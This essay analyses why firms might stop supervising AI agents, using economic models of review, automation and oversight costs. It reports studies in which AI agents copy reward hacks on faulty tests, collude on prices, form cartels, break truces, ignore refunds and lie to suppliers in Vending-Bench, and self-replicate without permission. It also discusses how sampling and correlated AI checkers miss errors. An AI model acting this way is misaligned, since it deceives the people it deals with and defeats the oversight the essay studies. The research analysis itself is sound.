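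OpenAI has measured what happens when skilled people use agents every day. Its figures from November, which appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), concern the tasks that its own researchers gave to agents:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
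| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have started giving agents different tasks, so better models may not explain the whole increase. The results also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of new models for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models.

Even OpenAI mostly delegates work to agents, rather than decisions. Its earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), said that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. But researchers already rely heavily on the agents. In the November survey, the median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. The top tenth of users each use at least $23,000 worth of agent computing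 a day, and they presumably can't read everything the agents produce.

### Using AI and letting it decide

Official statistics cover all firms that use AI, a much larger group than the firms that let it make decisions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. Its definition includes software that turns speech into text, so a firm that only uses AI to transcribe meetings counts the same as one whose agent buys all its supplies.

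Records of how people use AI models give a slightly better measure of delegation. In its Economic Index of September 2025, Anthropic reported that users of its Claude app handed over a whole task, with little further involvement, in 39% of conversations, up from 27% eight months earlier. Among businesses that connected their own software to the model, 77% of use was some form of automation. But Anthropic's next report, in January 2026, found that working together with Claude was again more common in the app than automation, by 52% to 45%.

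These are one company's customers, and handing over a whole task often doesn't mean handing over a decision. Someone who asks Claude to translate a contract hands over the whole translation but still decides whether to sign.

Purchases are a clearer case, because the agent spends somebody's money. The amounts seem to be tiny so far. The x402 payment system moved $24 million in thirty days, about 0.02% of what Americans spend online in a month, based on US Census Bureau figures for 2025. This comparison could overstate or understate agents' spending, because some x402 payments may come from simple programs, and an agent that pays with its owner's bank card may look like a human shopper in the records.

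Software has made large numbers of financial decisions for much longer than AI agents have. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, estimated in 2016 that high-frequency trading accounted for about 55% of US share trading. In this kind of trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each order. Online shops also use software to help set prices. In 2017, a European Commission inquiry found that about half of the online retailers it surveyed tracked their competitors' prices, and two-thirds of those used software to do it. Many then adjusted their own prices. In some markets, pricing programs might even learn to keep prices high together.

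These programs act without anyone reviewing individual decisions, which is the fourth of the five levels of delegation. But most are too narrow to count as AI agents. A trading program can't decide to open a café. People choose its strategy and set its limits, and an exchange can stop trading when prices move too sharply. Automated trading shows that firms will give up reviewing individual decisions when speed is profitable enough, but not that they will do the same when choosing what to produce or whom to hire.

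### How supervision loosens in practice

Firms rarely publish a record of how much they check their agents, so it is hard to see them move from one level to the next. A medical pilot in the US state of Utah is an unusually clear exception. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a state-approved system from the company Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. The pilot began on 5 October, and the supervision loosens in three stages:

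- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription, so the system acts only after approval (level 2).
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards (level 3).
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. Most prescriptions go out without any individual review, which is close to level 4.

This is a cautious design. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so a mistake should rarely be serious. In the early stages, the physicians can learn how often the system makes mistakes before they stop checking everything.

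Sampling catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the system wrote 200 prescriptions a week, two of them were wrong, and a physician checked 20 at random. The physician would have about a one in five chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. If 40 prescriptions were wrong, the physician would almost certainly see at least one.

The pilot also shows how delegation can expand through a series of reasonable steps. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, which is a simpler decision than issuing a new prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug. However, the state has to agree to each of these steps, and it can end the pilot if the results are bad. A company can stop checking the orders its purchasing agent places without needing permission, and it may not record the change.

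### How far away is the scenario?

The economy is still a long way from being autonomous. There is no sign that agents make most of the decisions in any large industry without effective review. Most documented business use of AI is advice or work that a person can still check. In narrow areas such as share trading, programs act without a person reviewing each decision, but within limits that people set. Level 5, at which agents allocate capital, exists mainly in trials like MMM-Bench, for which a research company provided the total capital of $15,000.

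It is much harder to estimate how many years away that is. OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, and the best score on freelance projects has risen sixfold. But both measure ability, and firms may be slow to rely on a new ability or may decide not to.

The available figures could also understate how much decision-making people have already handed over, because they record who formally approves a decision, not whether that person understood it. A manager who approves four hundred orders a day without reading them would count in any survey as a human decision-maker. Finding such cases would require measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. No national statistics office publishes either number.

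## Why would firms keep delegating if they could see the danger?

A company can see a danger and still add to it if most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision and the decision-maker doesn't pay for it. Pollution is the usual example. A firm that stops checking its AI agents could also create an externality, because the agents' mistakes can hurt suppliers, customers and rivals as well as the firm.

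### Twenty firms and a shared risk

Suppose 20 firms each employ people to review their agents' decisions. A firm that drops human review gains £3 million a year, but it also makes an industry-wide accident more likely, such as a price crash that starts with one agent's mistake. The added risk creates an expected loss of £10 million a year, split equally among the 20 firms, so the firm that dropped review bears only £0.5 million of it.

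| | The firm keeps review | The firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival drops review** | 0 | +2.5 |
| **All 19 rivals drop review** | −9.5 | −7 |

A firm that drops review gains 3 but causes 0.5 of damage to each of the 20 firms, including itself. This leaves it 2.5 better off whatever its rivals do, so dropping review is what game theorists call a "dominant strategy". All 20 firms therefore drop it, and each gains 3 but suffers 10 in damage, a net loss of 7. They would all have been better off keeping review. A warning would not help, because the firms in this example already know all the figures.

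The numbers are invented, and the result depends on some assumptions. The firms decide separately and only once, nobody makes them pay for harm to others, and customers don't care whether a person checks the agents. Several changes would reverse the result:

- **Fewer firms.** If there were only three, each would bear 3.33 of its own damage, which is more than the gain of 3, so each would keep review. With four firms, the share falls to 2.5 and they drop it.
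- **Liability.** A firm would keep review if dropping it brought expected fines or compensation claims of more than 2.5.
- **Customers who care.** The same is true if customers would pay the firm over 2.5 more for reviewed decisions.
- **A binding agreement.** Seven firms acting as one would keep review, because together they would bear 3.5 of the damage from each member that dropped it. But any member could still gain 2.5 by quietly cheating, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties.
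- **Repeated dealings.** Firms that compete for years could punish a rival that drops review by dropping it too. They would have to notice first, and a firm can stop reading its agents' orders without telling anyone.

If the expected loss were 2 instead of 10, all the firms would still drop review, but each would end up with a net gain of 1. Delegation would then benefit the whole industry, as it presumably does in many real cases.

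### The layoff trap

Firms already have to decide how many workers to replace with AI, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) found the same structure in that decision in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The externality in their model is lost spending. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays them off reduces sales for the whole industry.

In the model, each of N identical firms has the same number of tasks. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms start with the tasks that are easiest to integrate, and each further task is harder. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost income, for example through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. Firms share the industry's sales equally, so the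 one that automates the task loses only ℓ/N.

A firm goes on automating until integrating the next task costs as much as the firm would gain from it. If k measures how quickly integration gets harder, the share of tasks it automates is:

(s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms instead chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count all the lost sales, and the share would be:

(s − ℓ) / k

In one set of the paper's illustrative values, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their income. If the wage w and the parameter k are both set to 1, each automated task saves a firm 0.7 and costs the industry 0.35 in sales. In an industry of seven firms, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although automating 35% would maximize their joint profit. Workers and owners both end up poorer than they would at 35%.

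Rivals' choices don't appear in the firm's formula, so its best choice is the same whatever they do, which makes automation a dominant strategy. A monopoly would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself. The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows and as AI improves. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating more, but these gains cancel out when all the firms do it.

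Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then tested six policies in the model:

| Policy | Does it reduce excess automation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | No | It raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates |
| Tax on profits | No | It shrinks the profit from every choice in the same proportion |
| Retraining | Partly | Workers who find new jobs go on spending |
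| Company shares for workers | Partly | Workers spend some of the profits, but no firm would choose to share them |
| Agreements between firms | Partly at best | Each member gains by breaking the agreement |
| Tax on each automated task | Yes | The firm pays for the sales that its rivals lose |

In the seven-firm example, the right tax would be 30% of the wage for each automated task. A government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and a country that introduced the tax alone might drive the work abroad. The basic income result applies to equal payments to everyone. Paying only people who had lost their jobs would work more like retraining, because it would replace some of the lost spending.

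This is a theoretical model, and its result changes if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, because their spending would then rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because people who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered lasting losses of income. But they acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the predicted fall in profits would show up.

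The model is also about jobs rather than control, so it applies only indirectly to the autonomous economy scenario. It is useful here mainly because it shows that foresight doesn't stop this kind of race, and that a basic income or a tax on profits can redistribute money without changing a firm's incentive to automate.

### How speed makes review more expensive

In the 20-firm example, the gain from dropping review was always 3. In a real market it would probably grow as more firms dropped review, because waiting for human review puts a firm at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't wait.

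Suppose a purchasing manager takes ten minutes to check an order. If suppliers change their prices once a day, the delay hardly matters. If the suppliers' agents change prices every minute, prices change ten times before the order goes out, and another firm's agent may already have taken the best offer. The firm therefore has a reason to let its agent order without approval. Doing so speeds up the market a little more for everyone else.

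A few firms can start this process in an industry where most would rather keep review. Suppose a firm gains 0.3 by dropping review while all 19 rivals keep it. That is less than the 0.5 of damage it would bear, so it keeps review. Suppose also that the gain rises by 0.2 for each rival that operates without review. If two of the firms are start-ups that never hired reviewers, the gain for each of the others is 0.7, so they all drop review. Once all 20 firms operate without review, a firm that brought it back would give up a gain of 4.1.

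Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects firms to save money by removing reviewers who have found nothing to correct for months or years.

As AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to oversee it effectively also becomes prohibitively expensive, according to a finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. One likely reason is that an employer can't easily tell a reviewer who found no mistakes from one who didn't look. Agents can also produce far more work than people can feasibly verify, a difference called the measurability gap.

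The need for speed alone is unlikely to push people out of the largest decisions. A share trader can lose money by waiting a second, but a company that spends two years building a factory can take a week to review the plan. Time pressure could still weaken that review, because the board may rely on sales forecasts that agents made and nobody checked.

### Does competition favour selfish agents?

Everything so far could happen even if each agent did exactly what its owner wanted. Hendrycks argues that competition also changes what the agents are like. The argument has six premises:

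1. **Agents vary.** Firms adapt them to different jobs and give them different limits. One firm might tell its agent not to break the law, and another might tell it not to get caught.
2. **New agents resemble earlier ones.** Developers modify successful models and reuse their designs and training data, and agents can imitate one another.
3. **Some agents spread more than others.** Firms buy more of the agents that work well, and developers copy their rivals' best designs.
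4. **Competition weakens safety measures.** Even if some developers build safe agents, others may outsell them with less careful ones. Hendrycks points out that developers moved from programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand.
5. **Selfish traits help agents spread.** An agent with looser limits has more ways to succeed. One that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is, and one that is hard to switch off will stay in use for longer.
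6. **Cooperation won't protect people.** Animals often help relatives or others that can return the favour. Advanced agents would be more like each other than like people, and would eventually have little to gain from people's help.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, in the broad sense of expanding AI's influence at people's expense.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants spread more than others. Web browsers meet these conditions, and AI agents fairly clearly do too. But the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Suppose half of all agents are deceptive, and in each generation firms make 1.2 copies of every deceptive agent for each copy of an honest one. After ten generations, 86% of agents are deceptive. If buyers dislike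 deception and firms make only 0.9 copies instead, the share falls to 26%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so the argument depends on whether deception helps an agent to sell.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models. In the sales version, a model wrote pairs of pitches for real products, and 20 simulated customers chose the one they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. They ran similar contests for votes and social media attention, and looked for five kinds of harmful behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product or inventing facts.

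Training made harmful behaviour more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models were told to be truthful. In one case, the trained model won about 56% of sales contests against the version from before training, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In another, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

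These results support the claim that competition can reward deception without anyone intending it. The effect was small, though, with about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. The experiment also left out the main way buyers punish dishonest sellers, because the simulated customers never received the product and so could not return it, complain or buy from someone else next time.

### Breeders and buyers

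In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but think it has more in common with dog breeding than with evolution in the wild. Many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders chose which dogs could reproduce and got rid of aggressive ones. Developers have even more control. They decide which models to build and release, can redesign a model instead of waiting for small changes to add up, and have good reason to discard one that deceives its users.

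Boudry and Friederich add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and a poor safety record can ruin them. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer, under strict regulation.

The comparison with airlines works well for mistakes that hurt the firm using the agent. A company whose purchasing agent orders the wrong fabric will soon look for another agent. But a plane crash is easy to see, kills the airline's own customers, and everyone knows which airline was responsible. In the 20-firm example, 95% of the damage falls on other firms, so the firm using the agent has little reason to replace it. An agent that quietly exploited its owner's suppliers might even become more popular.

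Boudry and Friederich also concede that an army could deliberately breed lethal AI systems, so a "domesticated" system isn't necessarily safe. They acknowledge that developers understand neural networks much less well than engineers understand aircraft. And they agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human control, selection could make them selfish and dangerous.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with breeding is too reassuring. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that developers are not the only ones who choose. A developer might select an obedient model, but a platform might then favour the versions that hold users' attention, and the market rewards whichever firm releases its product first. Boudry answers that selection by many parties is still breeding,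 and that any harm would come from human motives such as profit rather than from blind evolution.

That answer may be right about evolution, but it isn't very reassuring here. The autonomous economy scenario is about firms pursuing profit, and a harmful trait does the same damage whether it was selected by blind evolution or by firms trying to increase sales.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) mainly argues that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in computers. Self-copying could remove the human control that the comparison with breeding depends on, though the experiments don't show that such copies could survive and compete for long outside a laboratory.

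### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread without anyone building or buying a new agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

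When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

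Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

These experiments add to Hendrycks's argument, which mentions imitation but relies mostly on firms choosing some agents over others. In the experiments, the models stayed the same and only the work they could see changed. A firm that tested one of these agents alone would have found it fairly honest, but could have badly misjudged how it would behave in a team. Imitation also makes it riskier to replace human reviewers with automatic checks, because one bad decision that passes the check can become an example for all the other agents.

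Some of the results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which suggests that developers can train agents to resist this influence. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking may depend on the task. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem. The cheats were all in programming, and they didn't give the agents more power or make them harder to switch off. They are evidence that rule-breaking can spread, but not that agents become selfish as the 2023 story requires.

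### The case for slow and careful delegation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but remained tools. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They expect people to keep control of it, partly because they think its effects will take decades to spread through the economy.

Their argument separates three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal work. A developer creates a new language model, someone turns it into a useful research tool, and then law firms decide whether to adopt it. The first stage can move very fast while the last remains slow. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* describes their evidence from fields where mistakes are dangerous. Many systems in those fields still use decades-old statistical methods, and a widely known program for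 predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed poorly in practice.

Firms can also keep some control without having a person approve every decision. *AI as Normal Technology* describes other methods, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. A firm could let an agent place orders in seconds but stop it automatically if spending rose too fast. The need for speed would then be a weaker reason to give up control.

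Firms also have good commercial reasons to supervise their agents. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one of every 100 orders, and each mistake costs the firm £500. A reviewer who catches every mistake saves the firm £5 per order on average. If review costs £2 per order, a firm that drops it loses an average of £3 per order. This fits the evidence so far, as agents still make many costly mistakes and most firms that use them keep people involved.

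But the commercial value of review falls as agents improve. If the agent makes only one mistake in 1,000 orders, review saves the firm 50p per order, so a sensible firm stops paying £2 for it. If each mistake also costs other people £5,000, review would be worth £5.50 per order to society, but the firm would still drop it. Careful firms can therefore supervise their agents well for years, then stop while the remaining mistakes still do serious harm to others.

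Liability could close this gap by making the firm pay the other £5,000. It works best when a victim can prove which firm caused the loss, such as when an agent orders goods and doesn't pay for them. It works much less well when thousands of agents together cause a price crash, or when the harm is a gradual loss of skills for which nobody can claim compensation.

Slow adoption is also a weaker safeguard in some industries than in others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it lets AI treat patients, but an online shop can let an agent change its prices right away. Agents can often use the email, websites and payment systems that firms already have, so adopting agents may take less rebuilding than adopting electricity did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects more broadly that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than a normal technology.

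Narayanan himself seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their major decisions to AI, in an interview described in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* If so, part of the disagreement is about timing. Over several decades, courts and regulators might learn to make firms pay for the harm their agents do to others, which would remove the incentive in the 20-firm example. If firms hand over the same decisions within a few years, the incentive may have had most of its effect before the law makes them pay for that harm.

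## Why might the harm go unnoticed?

People notice some failures almost at once. On 6 May 2010, a large investment fund used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Other trading programs reacted to the falling price and to one another, and within minutes the Dow Jones share index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. An exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most of the losses had disappeared within half an hour.

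US regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation of the Flash Crash, but they acted sooner. From June, exchanges had to pause trading in any of the largest companies' shares if their price moved by 10% in five minutes.

Suppose the pricing agents at two coat companies each learn that if one cuts its price, the other will too, so both stop cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion. If it makes coats cost 30% more, nothing crashes, and customers have no way to know what they would have paid otherwise. Both companies can honestly say they never discussed prices with a competitor. American and European law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement or some other contact between firms, and an investigator would find neither.

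### Prices that rise without an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known early evidence. Its sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, records how profitable each one was and gradually favours the more profitable ones. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

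These programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them, so it was doubtful that firms would use them. Language models don't have the first problem, because firms buy them already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Two agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. Each agent could see both prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperating with a competitor or that the competitor was also an AI system.

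The paper's formula for demand makes it possible to work out what was at stake. If each unit costs $1 to make, the results for one period are:

| | Price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both firms compete** | $1.47 | 47 | $22.30 |
| **Both charge the price that maximises their joint profit** | $1.92 | 36 | $33.80 |
| **One firm undercuts a rival that charges $1.92** | $1.66 | 62 | $41.20 |

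A firm that undercuts its rival gains $7.40 in that period. If the rival responds with a price war, the firm loses $11.50 in each period of the war, compared with keeping prices high. An agent that expects retaliation therefore has good reason to keep its price high, even if the two firms have never been in contact.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with instructions not to undermine profitability, and 21 times with a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units. The agents set prices above the competitive level in both cases, and with the first instructions the firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopoly.

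The agents' notes suggest why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding them, and had the agent choose its prices again. The agent set substantially higher prices.

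A shopkeeper who used such an agent could easily miss all this. An honest business might write either set of instructions. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. They also cite a law firm that advises companies not to publish information about their pricing software, because regulators or plaintiffs could interpret it as communication with competitors. This secrecy also makes the software harder for outsiders to examine.

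The market in this experiment was very simple, and no new seller could enter it. But the result also held with unequal demand, different kinds of pricing software and the newer GPT-5.2.

The size of the extra profit depends on the model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four companies. On a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits, markets in which every seller used Claude or Gemini reached 72% to 79%. DeepSeek markets reached 24%, and GPT markets gained nothing. Customers in the GPT markets were still harmed, because the agents had raised prices beyond even the monopoly level and lost too many sales to gain from it. An investigator who looked for unusually high profits would have missed the overpricing.

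Mixing different models in a market did not reliably reduce collusion either. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee found that adding Gemini made collusion worse, because Gemini both started with and settled on the highest prices.

### Price-fixing by email

Agents sometimes collude openly when they can communicate. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run simulated vending machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade, but Andon Labs scores each agent only on its own bank balance.

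Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described similar behaviour in June. In a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one Arena run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but then considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

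Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it also broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across those games. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. The agents could report problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody stepped in.

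Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in September that the next version, Opus 5.5, had considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Developers can apparently change this behaviour from one model to the next. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one case, it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, a supplier matched a quote that the agent had made up.

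A real supplier would probably never learn of the lie, and the company using the agent would have lower costs and no reason to investigate. Andon Labs found out because it could compare the agent's emails with its purchase records and written reasoning.

Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated, from only a few simulations, that what the model refuses to do might depend on how easy a behaviour is to detect rather than how much harm it does. If so, training that penalises the misconduct people catch could fail to remove misconduct that goes unnoticed.

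### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a more general reason why harm might go unnoticed. They argue that AI is making work much cheaper to do but not much cheaper to check. Their model gives every task two costs, one for doing it and one for checking it.

The cost to automate is what it costs to have an agent do the task. It falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what it costs a person to establish whether the result is good:

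cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the real outcome becomes clear, and S is the expert's experience. If the wage is £50 an hour, the outcome takes eight hours to become clear, and S is 4, verification costs £100. If S falls to 2, perhaps because automation has taken over the work that juniors used to learn from, the cost rises to £200. A firm with £150 to spend on checking the task would stop checking it.

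Even if an expert spends only a few minutes on the check, the wait for the outcome matters because the expert remains responsible until then. A buyer can see a fabric's colour on delivery, but may need a year to find out whether the supplier was reliable.

The two costs divide all tasks into four groups:

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
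| **An agent is cheaper than a person** | "Safe industrial zone", such as matching invoices to orders | "Runaway risk zone", such as choosing suppliers for the next five years |
| **A person is still cheaper** | "Human artisan zone", such as sewing an unusual repair | "Pure tacit zone", such as judging what people will want to wear in ten years |

The examples in the table are invented. The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check.

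Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Agents can do 60 of them more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 50, but only 35 tasks are in both groups. The verifiable share is 35%, the measurability gap is 10 percentage points, and firms have a reason to automate 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Agents then improve and become cheaper at 90 tasks, while people can still afford to check only 50, including 45 of those 90. The number of unchecked tasks rises from 25 to 45, but the verifiable share also rises, from 35% to 45%, which looks like progress.

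Catalini and colleagues derive from these definitions that the share of tasks agents do more cheaply than people approaches 100% as computing power grows. The verifiable share can never exceed the share that people can afford to check, so reviewers' loss of experience can reduce it even while agents improve. Bigger checking budgets, faster feedback and more experienced reviewers increase the share that people can afford to check.

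They also derive how closely agents will follow human intentions in the long run. With T for the human effort spent on oversight, g for the measurability gap (if it is positive) and η for how readily agents drift away from what people want, the level of alignment settles at:

T / (T + ηg)

If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, raising oversight from 0.1 to 0.5 raises alignment from 20% to 56%. But this result follows from Catalini and colleagues' assumption that agents drift further from people's intentions as the gap widens. They don't estimate this relationship from data. It isn't obvious why an agent that nobody retrains would change just because nobody is checking it, although the world around it may change and make its old behaviour harmful.

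They also assume the formulas for both costs and a penalty for letting AI check AI. The model counts unchecked work as adding nothing to useful output, although an agent that orders the right fabric helps the company even if nobody looks at the order. The model is therefore a good explanation of why firms might check a shrinking share of what agents do, but much weaker evidence that the unchecked work will go wrong.

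Catalini and colleagues think an economy run by AI agents could become a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity is enormous but people get little real value from it. They give the example of an AI tutor that gets excellent ratings from students because it gives them the answers, while they learn less and less. The paper sketches this outcome without proving it, and leaves the full mathematical treatment to a later version.

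### What a sample can reveal

Firms can check a sample of their agents' decisions instead of all of them, but if the sample doesn't grow with the number of decisions, reviewers can miss a rise in harm. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are bad. Reviewers check 200 at random and find, on average, 2 of the 100 bad ones. The company then expands to 100,000 decisions a day, and the error rate stays at 1%, so there are 1,000 bad decisions. The reviewers still check 200 and find an average of 2. Their daily report looks the same, even though the average number of bad decisions they miss has risen from 98 to 998.

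A competent manager would reply that the report contains all the information she needs. If 2 of the 200 decisions checked were bad, she can estimate that about 1% of all 100,000 were bad, or 1,000. The estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on how many decisions the reviewers check, so it doesn't get worse as the company grows. One day's estimate is fairly rough, since 2 bad decisions in 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 3.6%. After thirty days, the reviewers would have checked 6,000 decisions and found about 60 bad ones, which narrows the range to 0.8% to 1.3%.

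This is a strong reply. Factories have controlled quality by sampling for about a century. The sample shows that the other 998 bad decisions exist, even though it doesn't identify them, and a company that knows its agents' error rate can decide whether to fix the agents or stop using them.

Checking a sample of decisions works only if the reviewers can recognise a bad one. If they miss half of the bad decisions in the sample, they will estimate 500 when there are 1,000. If they can't recognise a certain kind of fault, they will estimate that it never happens, even if they check ten times as many decisions. Managers can measure how often reviewers miss known kinds of error by planting examples among the decisions, but they can't do this for errors that nobody has thought of.

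Some harms can't be seen in any single decision. A reviewer who checks 200 coat prices might find every one reasonable, because rival companies charge about the same. The harm is in the pattern of prices across companies, and no company's reviewers can see the instructions or notes of a rival's AI agents.

Sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters in advance. Suppose 1% of decisions are bad and each bad one costs £500, for an average loss of £5 per decision. Suppose also that one decision in 50 million loses £500 million, which adds an average of £10 per decision. The rare disasters then cost twice as much on average as all the ordinary mistakes together. At 100,000 decisions a day, one would happen about every 500 days, and the chance that the disastrous decision was in that day's sample would be only one in 500.

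The company could improve its chances of catching a harmful order by checking every very large order and only a sample of the small ones. That helps when an order's size makes the danger obvious, but less when the disaster begins with a small order for a faulty component that goes into every product.

Companies could also have AI systems check all 100,000 decisions, which would cost far less than employing people to do it. Suppose an AI checker catches 90% of the 1,000 bad decisions and misses 100. If a second checker makes unrelated mistakes, it catches 90% of those and leaves 10. But if both checkers learned from similar data and neither recognises the kind of fault behind those 100 decisions, the second checker catches none of them. The company would then be no safer than with one checker, even though two had approved those decisions. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be a serious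 problem, though firms would have to measure how much the mistakes of real checkers overlap.

### When the figures look good

Managers and governments track the outcomes they care about through proxies such as sales, output and customer ratings, rather than by reading individual decisions. These proxies can improve even when the outcomes do not.

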